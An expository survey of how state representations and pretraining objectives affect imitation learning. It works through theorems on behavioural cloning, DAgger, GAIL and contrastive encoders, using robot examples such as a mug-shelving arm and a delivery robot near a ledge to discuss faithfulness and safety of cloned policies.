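# Representation learning in imitation learning: effects on the safety and faithfulness of copied behaviour

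## How imitation learning uses state representations

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by copying an expert, who may be a person or another program. Engineers use it to teach robot arms and self-driving cars, and to make small language models reproduce the outputs of larger ones. The learner starts from demonstrations, which are recordings that pair each observation (a camera image, a set of sensor readings, a game screen) with the action the expert took at that moment. From these it builds a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions and is now usually a neural network. In the basic setting, the learner gets no score for how well it does the task.

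Suppose a robot arm has to lift a mug from a table and set it on a shelf. A person steers the arm through the task fifty times while a camera films it, and the recording stores an image and a motor command several times a second. A colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, but the right command depends on far fewer: the position of the gripper, whether it is open, where the mug stands, which way its handle points, and how much room the shelf has. The network has to reduce each image to a much shorter list of numbers before choosing a motor command. That list is the state representation, and the policy cannot respond to anything in the image that the list leaves out.

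### Copying actions, and how errors build up

The simplest method, behavioural cloning (BC), treats the recordings as an ordinary prediction problem. Given an observation x, the network assigns a probability π(a | x) to each possible action a, and training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, write the quantity to maximise as an expected log probability:

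L(θ) = average of log π_θ(a | x) over the recorded pairs (x, a)

The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss on a pair is about 0.1 if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives that action a probability of 0.01. For continuous commands, such as the speed of a joint, *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna, 2023) instead minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded commands.

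The average covers only situations that the expert reached. Once the policy controls the arm, its own actions determine what the camera sees next, and those situations may differ from the recorded ones. This difference is called distribution shift. Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of error at each step and the task takes 100 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run with no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Such errors would be tolerable if each spoiled only one step, but a gripper that closes too early may knock the mug to a spot where it never stood in any demonstration, and the 1% figure doesn't measure how well the policy performs there.

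*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound for a cloned policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the policy's total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is the highest total cost possible, so it rules nothing out. The paper also cites an example where the learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it, so one wrong output corrupts the next input. At the same error rate, the formula for this example gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if errors did not propagate.

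Errors do not compound this way in every task. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that BC's apparent disadvantage against methods that keep consulting the expert disappears if the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. Where errors do compound, more demonstrations of the same kind may not fix the problem. Ross and colleagues cloned a near-optimal planner that plays Super Mario Bros., and the copy often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a good distance away, so no recording showed Mario standing right next to an obstacle, and adding more recordings did not change this.

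Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which trains a first policy on the expert's recordings, lets that policy act, and asks the expert what the right action would have been in each state it reached. It adds those answers to the data, trains again on everything, and repeats. In a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, training on more expert laps did not make plain cloning fall off less often, while DAgger produced a policy that never fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. DAgger also has a better guarantee, with extra cost that grows in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake. But it needs the expert to stay available and an unfinished policy to run in the world. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) note in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that, for driving, it may not be possible to put a human driver into the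 dangerous situations that a half-trained policy would reach.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, a method that needs no expert input beyond the initial demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the policy learns by reinforcement to produce pairs that the discriminator cannot tell apart. GAIL therefore matches the whole distribution of states and actions along a run (the occupancy measure), so training penalises a policy that drifts away from the expert's states. On a simulated walking humanoid, GAIL reached expert performance with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning (BC) never exceeded 60% of it. On Reacher, a simple reaching task, BC needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needs a lot of interaction with the environment, comparable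 to the amount used to train the expert from rewards.

### The encoder and the action head

Each of these policies can be divided into an encoder φ, which turns the observation x into a representation, and an action head h, often a small network, which turns the representation into an action. The policy computes h(φ(x)). If the encoder gives the same representation to two states in which the expert acts differently (aliasing), no action head can distinguish them.

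BC can train both parts at once from the demonstrations alone. But when there are few demonstrations, the encoder has little to learn from, so researchers often give it an additional training goal, called a representation objective. Some pretrain the encoder on this objective before imitation, while others train jointly by adding the objective to the imitation loss. Pretraining can use data that is easier to collect or more plentiful than demonstrations of the task at hand. In one of their three groups of tasks, Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on recordings of random behaviour as well as the demonstrations. Brandfonbrener and colleagues pretrained on hundreds or thousands of recordings of other tasks and then imitated a new task from as few as two demonstrations.

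After pretraining, researchers can either freeze the encoder and train only the head, or fine-tune the encoder along with the head. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prefer freezing because it allows a clean comparison between encoders, while Chen and colleagues fine-tune in their pretraining experiments. Freezing is a stricter test of the pretrained representation, but it also commits the policy to whatever information that representation kept. If pretraining removed the angle of the mug's handle, a head on a frozen encoder can never use it, whereas fine-tuning can in principle recover it if the demonstrations show clearly enough that it matters.

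Image augmentation changes the training data and leaves the network as it is. The programmer makes altered copies of each training image (shifted by a few pixels, rotated a little, changed in colour) and labels them all with the expert's original action. This assumes that the alteration doesn't change the right action. The assumption is often true, and the gain is then large. In Chen and colleagues' tests, augmentation raised BC's average return on a reaching task from 452 to 874, but lowered it from 940 to 730 on a task where a mechanical finger spins an object. They attribute the drop to rotation, because the best action depends on the finger's angle, so rotating the image without changing the label trains the learner to take the wrong action.

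### What each objective keeps

Behavioural cloning (BC) trains the encoder to keep whatever helps predict the expert's recorded actions. Representation objectives replace that training signal or add another to it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) illustrates the difference with a mug task much like the one above. In its example, imitation compares a proposed action with the expert's, while predictive learning compares a forecast with what the camera later recorded. Developers can combine the two at different stages of training.

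In **reconstruction**, a decoder redraws the image from the representation, and training minimises the difference from the original. This rewards the encoder for keeping whatever affects many pixels, so the pattern of the tablecloth may matter more than the handle of the mug. Still, reconstruction can preserve a lot of information about the physical state. In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, Kosova and Croce (2026) trained two identical video encoders in one simulated environment, one to reconstruct pixels and one to predict features. The reconstructing encoder retained substantially more information about the physical state. The predicting encoder accumulated less error when the researchers chained many predictions together, and it seemed less sensitive to low-level visual changes. These results cover the representations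 and the forecasts made from them, but not how well a policy using either encoder would imitate.

**Contrastive learning** trains the encoder to give similar representations to images that belong together, such as two altered copies of one image or two successive frames, and different representations to images that do not. A common form of the objective, InfoNCE, maximises the log of the ratio between the true pair's similarity score and the average score across all candidates. This rewards any feature that distinguishes one image from the others in the batch. In CoinRun, a platform game, Chen and colleagues found that an encoder trained this way responded mainly to the shape of the background, which changes quickly as the character moves and so identifies a frame better than the obstacles the player must jump over. The finding rests on maps of which pixels influenced the encoder's output,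 so it is only suggestive.

**Self-prediction, or bootstrapping.** The network predicts the representation of a related observation, usually a future one, and never has to draw a picture. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) separates such methods from observation-predictive ones, which have to match the future observation itself. The difficulty is that an encoder which outputs the same numbers for every image would predict itself perfectly. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) describes a common way round this. A second, slow copy of the encoder supplies the targets, and its weights ξ follow the main encoder's weights θ by the rule

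ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ at 0.999, a typical value, each update moves the copy a thousandth of the way toward the encoder's current weights. No gradient passes through the copy, so the network cannot lower its error by making the targets easier. Training rewards the encoder for keeping information that can be predicted in its own representation. It does not directly reward keeping fine visual detail, so the encoder may discard a small detail that matters.

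In forward dynamics, the network predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, either as an image or as a choice among candidates. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, prove that, under ideal conditions, an encoder that does this as well as possible keeps enough information to learn the best policy for any reward. It also keeps every predictable detail that is irrelevant to the task, such as a clock ticking on the kitchen wall. The guarantee fails if the action is left out of the prediction. In a game where the player moves a gripper under falling fruit and has to open it in time, an encoder that predicted the future from the present alone failed to represent whether the gripper was open. The next action sets the gripper, so its present state doesn't help predict its future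 one.

**Inverse dynamics.** The network learns to predict which action came between two successive observations. This trains the encoder to keep information about what the action changes. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) shows this with a small triangle on a plane, using an objective that combines forward and inverse prediction. When the agent could move the triangle but not turn it, the encoder kept the position and blurred the orientation. It kept both when the agent could also turn the triangle. The encoder may therefore lose information that matters to the task but that the agent does not control. In the fruit-catching game of Rakelly and colleagues, the player does not control the fruit, and an encoder trained on inverse dynamics recorded its position poorly. They draw a parallel with driving, where the car does not control the colour of a stoplight, so the representation may omit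 it and the policy may drive through on red. Their agents learned from rewards rather than by imitation, but an imitator's head would be missing the same information. Brandfonbrener and colleagues still favour inverse dynamics for robot manipulation, based on their own tests. This may be partly because the arm can move much of what matters in those tasks.

### Four senses of a faithful copy

In this field, a "faithful" policy may be one that chooses the same actions as the expert when given the expert's observations, visits the same states when it acts by itself, earns the same return (the total reward over an episode), or relies on the same features of the scene. BC trains the policy to match the expert's actions, and GAIL trains it to match the expert's states and actions along a run. The value-based methods that Viano and colleagues study aim to match return, which they can do without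 matching the states visited. None of these methods directly compares the features that the expert and learner respond to.

Some senses of faithfulness coincide in an ideal case. Ho and Ermon cite a theorem that only one policy produces any given occupancy measure, so a learner that matched the expert's occupancy measure exactly would have the expert's policy. With finite data the match is approximate, and a learner can be faithful in one sense but not in another.

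Suppose that in the mug task, a kettle stands between the table and the shelf, and the expert always carries the mug past it on the left. The expert puts the mug on the upper shelf, or on the lower one if the upper is full. A small lamp on the shelf's edge lights up whenever the upper shelf is full, but the expert looks at the shelf and ignores the lamp.

Suppose three robot arms learn to put mugs on shelves by imitating an expert. The first takes a different route past the kettle but delivers every mug safely, so its return equals the expert's while its actions and the states it visits differ. The second agrees with the expert on 99% of the recorded images, but an early slip pushes the mug out of reach and it never recovers. It matches the expert's actions on the recordings and little else. The third chooses a shelf based on a lamp that lights when the upper shelf is full. As long as the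 lamp works, this learner matches the expert in actions, states and return, and no test in that kitchen will reveal a difference. If the bulb fails while the upper shelf is full, the arm drives the mug into the crockery. De Haan and colleagues call this kind of failure causal confusion. Their example is a driving policy that brakes because the brake light on the dashboard is on.

A closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions affect what it observes next, would reveal the learner that loses the mug. It would reveal the learner that follows the lamp only if the testers changed the lamp and the shelf independently.

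### What counts as safe

Safety is separate from all four. Here, a policy is safe if it avoids harmful states and, in unfamiliar states, either behaves acceptably or stops. A learner that copied a careless driver in every sense would drive carelessly. Return is also a poor measure of safety unless the reward accounts for harm. If the reward counts only delivered mugs, a robot arm that delivers every mug gets the maximum return even if it scrapes the wall each time.

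Unfamiliar states are harder for an imitator. A cloned network outputs an action for any image, even one unlike anything in the demonstrations, and BC trains it to stop only where the expert stopped. Whether stopping is acceptable also depends on the task, since a robot arm that halts while holding a mug does little damage but a car that halts on a motorway may cause a crash. A mechanism that uses the representation to decide when to stop works only if unfamiliar situations are represented differently from familiar ones, which may not be true for the learner that follows the lamp. If its encoder has kept the lamp and dropped the contents of the shelf, a full shelf under a dead bulb produces the same representation as an empty shelf on an ordinary morning.

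## Theorems on learning a representation before imitating

Training an encoder in advance leaves a policy less to learn from demonstrations, so the policy should need fewer of them. Several groups have proved versions of this claim. Their results differ in the encoder's training data (demonstrations by many experts, or recordings of any agent acting in the same environment) and in how they define matching the expert.

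### Demonstrations from many tasks

Arora, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization*, considered a learner that has demonstrations of T tasks and must then imitate an expert on a new one. The tasks share states and actions but may differ in their goals, starting positions and how the world responds. One expert might stack mugs while another hangs them on hooks. H is the number of steps in an episode.

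Each task t has its own action head, a matrix W_t that turns the representation into one score per action. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

π_t(a | s) = softmax(W_t φ(s))_a

All the heads share the encoder φ. Arora and colleagues set up the training as a bi-level problem, meaning one optimisation inside another. For a given encoder, the inner problem finds the best head for each task. The outer problem looks for the encoder whose best heads have the lowest average loss:

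minimise over φ: (1/T) Σ_t min over W_t of [average of −log π_t(a | s) on task t]

On the new task, the learner freezes the encoder and fits only a new matrix.

The guarantee needs every expert to be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state. It also needs at least one available encoder to suit every task. With the right head, this encoder must give the expert's action a probability of at least 1 − α in every state, for some α below ½. Finally, the old tasks and the new one must be independent draws from the same distribution. If each step costs at most 1, the clone's expected extra cost on a new task is then at most

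H² (2α + ε_gen)

where, leaving out constants,

ε_gen = G/(T√n) + R√K/√n + √(log(4/δ)/T)

Here n is the number of samples per task, K the number of actions, R the maximum length of a representation vector, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. G measures the flexibility of the class of encoders by how well they can fit random noise on the training states.

The formula is easier to read when the number of candidate encoders, |Φ|, is finite. The number of tasks then has to grow with log |Φ|, while the number of samples from the new task grows only with K. Suppose 1,000 on-off switches determine the encoder, so that log |Φ| is about 693, and the robot has four actions, so that K is 4. The samples needed are then proportional to 693 when learning from scratch and to 4 with a pretrained encoder, or about 170 times fewer. Arora and colleagues warn that such comparisons are only qualitative,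 because they set one upper bound against another. Extra demonstrations of the old tasks can't fully make up for having few tasks, since the last term of ε_gen shrinks only as the number of tasks, T, grows.

Pretraining does not reduce the factor H², which reflects the same compounding of errors as in Ross and colleagues' bound for plain cloning. For long tasks, the guarantee is therefore useful only if the shared encoder fits the experts almost perfectly.

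Arora and colleagues extend the result to demonstrations without actions, such as video. At each step, the learner looks for a policy that leads from the expert's current states to next states that a set of test functions cannot distinguish from the expert's. They adapted this idea from *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019). The method requires resetting the environment to any recorded state and trying a random action there, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in a physical environment. The main requirements on tasks and samples also grow by a factor of K², where K is the number of actions, so four actions increase them 16-fold. A further error term, which depends on how rich the set of test functions is, may remain however much data the learner has.

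Arora and colleagues tested both versions in two small simulations. The first was a combination lock with irrelevant noise in the observation, where one wrong action ends all reward for the rest of the episode. An encoder trained on a single expert helped, and training on more experts helped more. In the second, a simulated swimmer had to reach a target velocity. When the encoder was trained on only two or four experts, plain cloning outperformed the pretrained policy once it had enough demonstrations of the new task. They expected this, because training on the new task can't correct flaws in a frozen encoder. The encoders had a single layer and the swimmer's observation has eight numbers, so these tests are much simpler than learning from camera images.

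### Whether the old tasks suit the new one

Arora and colleagues' guarantee is an average over new tasks, and it could hold even if pretraining hurt on the one task that an engineer cares about. Chan, Pereida and Bergstra (2023), in *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning*, bound the error on a given target task. Their bound includes a number σ for how diverse the source tasks are relative to the target. With N samples from each of T source tasks and M from the target, the largest gap between the expert's and the clone's expected return from any starting state is at most

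(2√2/(1 − γ)²) · √(ε_gen + 2ζ)

where ζ reflects how well the policy class can represent the expert, and ε_gen shrinks as σ√(NT) and √M grow. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of a reward by γ for each step of delay, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the episode length H. Because of the outer square root, halving the part of the bound that depends on M takes 16 times as many target demonstrations.

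Chan and colleagues tested pretraining in four simulated environments. It outperformed plain cloning in the two harder ones, a running cheetah and a walker, and roughly matched it in the two easier ones. Adding source tasks and source data helped more than adding target data. But they have no practical way to measure σ before training, so an engineer can't use the theorem to decide whether fifty mug-stacking demonstrations will help with hooks.

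Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems*, get a stronger kind of guarantee for a narrower class of problems. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and each expert is a linear controller that keeps the system stable. Their theorem bounds the tracking error, which measures how far the learner's states stray from the expert's when each controls the system. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is

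k·n_x/(source data points) + k·n_u/(target data points)

where the state has n_x numbers, the action n_u and the representation k. With 50, 10 and 5 of these, a controller learned from scratch has 500 parameters, and the pretrained encoder leaves only 50 for the target demonstrations to determine. Longer recordings and more recordings of the same source tasks also reduce the encoder's error here, provided that the source tasks are varied enough to cover the target. This is a guarantee of faithfulness in the states visited, under the policy's own control.

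These methods all give each task its own head, so the learner must know which task each demonstration belongs to. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example where cloning fails without this information. The state is a direction, and each expert's action is that direction rotated by a task-specific angle. If the angles are random and unrecorded, every action is equally likely in every state across the whole dataset. The best single cloned policy therefore ignores the observation, and its encoder can map every image to zero, even with unlimited data. Inverse dynamics still works, because the next observation shows the action's effect regardless of the task.

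The new task may also combine pieces that the demonstrations show only separately. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) considers a policy that has learned to reach one goal and must continue to a second goal beyond it. The analysis supports representing a goal by how the demonstrators' combined behaviour moves between states over time. In the paper's tests, though, adding a simple self-predictive objective to cloning gave only limited generalisation.

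### Two states with one representation

An encoder that learns without the expert's demonstrations can produce aliasing, and whether that does any harm depends on which states it merges.

Suppose a delivery robot arrives on each run at one of two spots, equally often. At the ledge there is a drop on the right, and the expert turns left. In the hallway there is floor on both sides, and the expert turns right. A right turn at the ledge takes the robot to the bottom of the drop, and every other turn takes it to the same loading bay. If both spots share a representation, the action head has to use a single probability p of turning left. Its average loss is

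−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = ½, so the clone in effect tosses a coin at both spots. It falls on half of its visits to the ledge, or one run in four overall, and its chance of getting through ten runs is 0.75^10, about 6%. More demonstrations would only bring p closer to ½.

Now suppose there is no ledge. The robot always arrives in the hallway, under a lamp that flashes red or green at random, and the expert turns left on red and right on green. If the encoder drops the colour, the clone again turns left or right at random with equal probability. It agrees with the expert only half the time but reaches the loading bay on every run. Its return would match the expert's even if the left-hand route were slower, because both would take that route on half their runs. Merging the two states is harmless because each action has the same reward and consequences under either colour.

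### Learning the encoder from other recordings

Nachum and Yang (2021), in *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation with Contrastive Fourier Features*, turned this condition into a training objective with a guarantee. Their encoder learns from offline data, meaning existing recordings of states, actions, rewards and next states. The actions can be random, so nobody in the recordings has to be good at the task. Alongside the encoder they train two models that receive only the representation and the action. One predicts the reward and the other predicts the next state. Their errors on the offline data are

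J_R² = average of (true reward − predicted reward)²

J_T² = ½ × average KL divergence of the predicted next-state distribution from the true one

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. Theorem 2 then bounds the gap between the clone's return and the expert's:

gap ≤ (1 + √χ²) · ε + C · √(½ KL_clone)

with

ε = |A|/(1 − γ) · J_R + 2γ|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² · J_T

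C = 2R_max/(1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible size of a reward.

The cloning error, KL_clone, compares the clone with an averaged expert, which mixes the expert's actions across all states that share a representation. At the ledge and in the hallway, this averaged expert turns left half the time. The clone does the same, so its cloning error is zero, and only ε can indicate the drop.

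In the lamp example, the representation error ε is zero because the colour doesn't help predict the reward or the next state. At the ledge, the best next-state model gives a right turn even odds of ending in the bay or at the bottom of the drop. Its KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69, for right turns and zero for left turns. If the offline data came only from these two spots, J_T would be about 0.42, and with γ at 0.9 the bound would be about 150 R_max. Two policies' returns can differ by at most 20 R_max, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for this encoder. Training also tends to push the encoder to separate the two spots, since that lowers the prediction error.

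That reason weakens when the danger is rare. If the two spots make up one in a thousand of the offline states, merging them adds only about 0.0003 to the average divergence. An encoder with limited capacity may reach a lower average by using that capacity for other states, even though the clone would still fall on half of its visits to the ledge.

The χ² term measures the mismatch between the datasets by comparing how often the expert and the offline data visit each state. If the offline data covers 1,000 states evenly and the expert visits only ten of them, equally often, then χ² is 99 and the bound multiplies the representation error by about 11. If the expert visits a state that never appears in the offline data, there is no bound.

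The theorem also assumes that the offline actions are random. Nachum and Yang allow uneven choices as long as every action has at least some probability η in every state, but this multiplies the bound by 1/(|A|η). If the recorded robots turned right at the ledge once in a thousand visits, that factor is 500. If careful operators made all the recordings and never turned right there, η is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. The data must include real or simulated falls for the theorem to guarantee that the encoder distinguishes the ledge from the hallway.

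For a finite set of states, Nachum and Yang also work out how many demonstrations the encoder saves. With N demonstrations and |Z| possible representations, the expected gap is at most

(1 + √χ²) · ε + C · √(|Z||A|/N)

Plain cloning has a similar bound with ε at zero and the number of states in place of |Z|. An encoder that reduces 10,000 states to 100 representations therefore needs a hundredth of the demonstrations to bring the last term down to the same size. The first term stays the same however many demonstrations the expert provides. (The theorem as printed swaps the two distributions inside χ², but its proof uses the order in Theorem 2.)

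Nachum and Yang note that a more sophisticated imitation method, even one that keeps consulting the expert, could not make up for an encoder that merges very different observations.

### What the guarantee means for faithfulness

The theorem concerns return and does not assume that the expert's policy depends only on what the encoder keeps. When ε and the cloning error are both zero, the clone earns the same return as the expert but may choose different actions in individual states. In the hallway, the clone ignores the lamp, which the expert responds to, so a colleague who had learned to predict the robot's actions from the lamp would be wrong half the time.

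The clone visits the same states as often as the expert does, but it pairs them with different actions. A discriminator like GAIL's would detect red lamps followed by right turns. Whether this is a fault depends on what the copy is for. It doesn't matter for deliveries, but an engineer who uses the clone to study how the expert makes decisions would conclude that the expert turns at random.

### Bisimulation and why it can fail an imitator

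Bisimulation is an older rule for deciding which states may share a representation. *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (2024) gives a form in which two states may share one only if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) notes that exact grouping is impractical in continuous spaces, where a tiny change in rewards or dynamics breaks it. The usual substitute is a distance between states that adds the difference in their rewards to a distance between their next-state distributions.

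Practical methods based on this idea train the encoder so that the next representation is predictable. Nachum and Yang's objective instead trains the encoder to predict the next state itself, which avoids a failure that the first approach allows. Suppose the delivery robot's encoder merges the ledge with the hallway, and the loading bay with the bottom of the drop. Every turn then leads from the first group to the second, so the next representation is perfectly predictable. If the offline data starts only from states the expert visits, it contains no reward measured at the bottom of the drop, so the reward predictions look perfect too. The measured error is zero, but the clone still falls on one run in four. Nachum and Yang give a similar example with six states and three representations.

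The exact definition, applied to all states, would forbid merging the bay with the bottom of the drop, because their rewards differ. The failure comes from checking the rule only on average and only where there is data. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) does give a guarantee for such averages, showing that when the local prediction losses are small, states are on average close to their representations in bisimulation distance. This guarantee concerns how well the simplified model matches the environment, and does not establish that a policy restricted to the model's representations can reproduce an expert who used the full state.

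*Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* rules out aliasing by assuming that the expert acts identically in merged states, but checking this assumption requires knowing the expert's actions. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead treats the choice of representation as lossy compression. When a demonstrator is available, its algorithm trades the size of the representation against the performance still possible with it.

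### Results on Atari games

Predicting an entire next image is hard, so Nachum and Yang give the next-state model a form that only has to compare states:

P(s′ | z, a) ∝ ρ(s′) · exp(−‖z − g(s′, a)‖²/2)

Here z is the current representation, g is a second network and ρ is a fixed distribution over states. Training this model is a form of contrastive learning in which the true pair is a state and the state that followed it under the given action. The theorem therefore supports contrastive methods that predict forward in time given the action, but not those that only match altered copies of one image. In a second version, a fixed layer of random cosine functions (Fourier features) follows the trained network. A linear head is then enough for the guarantee, provided training has brought the gradient of the cloning loss close to zero.

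They tested both versions on 60 Atari games. The offline data for each game was 50 million steps recorded while a reinforcement learner trained, and the demonstrations were 10,000 steps from near the end of the same recording. On more than half the games, both versions improved on plain cloning by over 40%. Two bisimulation methods gave little improvement when trained separately from cloning. They improved more when the cloning loss could also adjust the encoder, but still did worse than the contrastive versions.

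The comparison fits the theory, but the setting was favourable. The demonstrations came from the offline data, so the encoder had seen every state in them, and the offline data included rewards. The gain was slightly larger when the researchers used only the later part of the recording, which is closer to the demonstrations. Scores also can't show whether a clone responded to the same parts of the screen as the player it copied.

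Experiments in robot manipulation give less support to forward prediction. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that heads on forward-prediction encoders had noticeably higher error even on their training demonstrations, which they interpret as aliasing. They suggest that forward prediction needs more data because the network has to learn how states look as well as what they are. These results don't contradict the theorem, because its guarantee holds only when the prediction error is small.

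### When nobody records the rewards

Imitation learning is most useful where there is no reward signal, but J_R cannot be measured without one. Nachum and Yang suggest replacing the reward model with an unknown constant, the average reward, which guarantees that J_R is at most R_max. The reward part of ε can then be as large as |A|R_max/(1 − γ). Two policies' returns can never differ by more than 2R_max/(1 − γ), so with two or more actions this worst case does not rule out any possible gap between them.

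The bound is tighter if rewards vary little, because with a constant prediction J_R is the standard deviation of the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 in 1% of the offline data and 0 otherwise, and there are four actions. The reward part is then about 0.4/(1 − γ), which is consistent with a clone that earns nothing while the expert earns a reward on 40% of its steps. More data would not reduce this figure, and calculating it requires recorded rewards.

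One useful exception is a reward that depends only on the state, not the action. The reward term then drops out, leaving only the next-state error J_T, which doesn't depend on the reward. A small J_T and a small cloning error together therefore limit the gap for every state-only reward up to the same maximum size, including a penalty nobody thought to specify for ending up at the bottom of a drop. This limit doesn't cover harm that depends on the action and leaves no trace in the recorded state, such as gripping a mug hard enough to weaken it.

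*TRAIL* (Yang, Levine and Nachum, 2021) drops the reward and bounds the difference between the states that the clone and the expert visit. It leaves the state unchanged and learns a simpler representation of the actions, again from offline data that may be random. This improved on ordinary imitation by up to four times on navigation and locomotion tasks. The policy still receives the full state, so the ledge and the hallway remain distinct inputs, but the method loses the benefit of compressing the observation.

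## Theorems on what the learner must be able to represent

The guarantees for pretrained encoders assume that some encoder and action head can together reproduce the expert's choices, or come close. Researchers use the word realizability for the assumption that the learner's class of functions contains the function it has to learn. Policy realizability means that the class contains the expert's policy. Value realizability means that it contains the expert's value function, which gives the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s if the expert makes every later choice:

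Q_E(s, a) = expected reward for taking a in s + expected reward from then on under the expert

For some experts, the value function is far easier to represent than the policy.

### Two corridors

Suppose a robot carries medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward. The left and right corridors are equally good, and a third route ends in a stairwell, where the robot falls. A screen by the pharmacy door shows 20 tiles, each black or white, and the expert chooses a corridor by looking up the pattern in an arbitrary table. A delivery earns 1 and a fall earns 0.

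A learner that copies the expert's policy needs the table, which has 2^20 entries, or about a million. Viano and colleagues analyse a family of tasks like this one, with one expert for every table that sends half the patterns each way. For n tiles, a policy class that contains all these experts must have at least 2^(2^n − n − 1) members. With 20 tiles, singling out one member takes over a million bits. The value function doesn't depend on the screen, because both corridors have value 1 and the stairwell has value 0. In Viano and colleagues' construction, a class with two adjustable numbers contains the value function of every expert in the family.

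The encoder therefore has to keep all 20 tiles for the policy and none of them for the value function.

The value function is simple only because the corridors are equally good. If the tiles showed which corridor was blocked, the value function would have to contain the table too. The task is also easy, since a robot that always goes left delivers every time. Viano and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their family of tasks, where the hard part is copying the expert exactly.

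### When the learner can represent the policy

Ross and colleagues' worst-case bound for cloning grows with the square of the episode length, which was a main argument for methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this disadvantage largely disappears if the policy is realizable. Their basic result covers a deterministic expert, a finite class Π of candidate policies and n demonstrations. Let R be the largest total reward possible in an episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, BC with the logarithmic loss produces a policy whose expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

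8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The episode length H does not appear in the bound. If 100 on-off switches determine the policy and δ is 0.05, about 5,840 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 10% of R, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

The proof measures error over whole runs instead of single steps. Until their first disagreement, the clone and the expert pass through the same states, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. A clone that disagrees with the expert somewhere in 1% of runs can therefore lose at most 1% of R. Ross and colleagues' bound still holds for a given error rate per step, but when the expert's policy is realizable, more demonstrations reduce the chance of any error in a run.

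Foster and colleagues also prove that consulting the expert does not improve on this for every policy class. They give a task with two states, two actions and rewards of up to 1 per step. For any learning method, some expert and reward make the expected loss at least a constant times H/n, even though no single mistake reduces the total reward by more than 1.

Interaction can still help in particular cases. One is a policy with separate parameters for every time step, though most neural policies use the same network throughout. Another is a two-step task, which Foster and colleagues call somewhat contrived, where the expert's first choice follows a complicated random rule. An offline learner has to learn that rule, while DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn a simple correction at the second. Interaction can also help when the recordings contain errors. As Viano and colleagues describe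 it, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers recordings in which some actions come from a policy other than the expert's. Offline methods that copy the policy then need exponentially many samples, but a method that also queries the expert does not.

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by cloning a controller for a simulated walker and a player of the Atari game BeamRider. After they scaled rewards to the expert's average, the clones' losses hardly increased as episodes grew from 50 steps to 500. Each clone had the same architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert's policy. In a third test, where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, losses grew with length. The researchers attribute this growth to the expert's network, which had to become more complex to handle longer strings.

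### When the learner can represent only the value function

A copy often has a smaller network than its expert, and *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the assumption of a realizable expert policy impractical. Viano and colleagues study what a learner can do with value realizability alone. Their algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning), starts from an identity. The expert's return minus the learner's return equals

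Σ_h average of [Q_E(s, expert's action) − Q_E(s, learner's action)]

where the average is over the states that the learner reaches at step h. The learner does not know Q_E and never observes a reward. But it has a class F of candidate functions that contains Q_E, so if the sum is small for every candidate, it is small for the true function.

OVI builds the policy one time step at a time. For step h, it does the following:

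1. Run the policy already learned for the earlier steps many times, and record the states it reaches at step h.
2. Ask the expert for an action in each of those states.
3. Start with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.
4. Find the candidate Q in F that rates the expert's answers furthest above the policy's current choices.
5. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(ηQ(s, a)), where η is a step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
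6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for a fixed number of rounds, then use the average of the policies from all rounds.

Because the policy for earlier time steps no longer changes, the states at step h stay the same while OVI works on the policy for that step.

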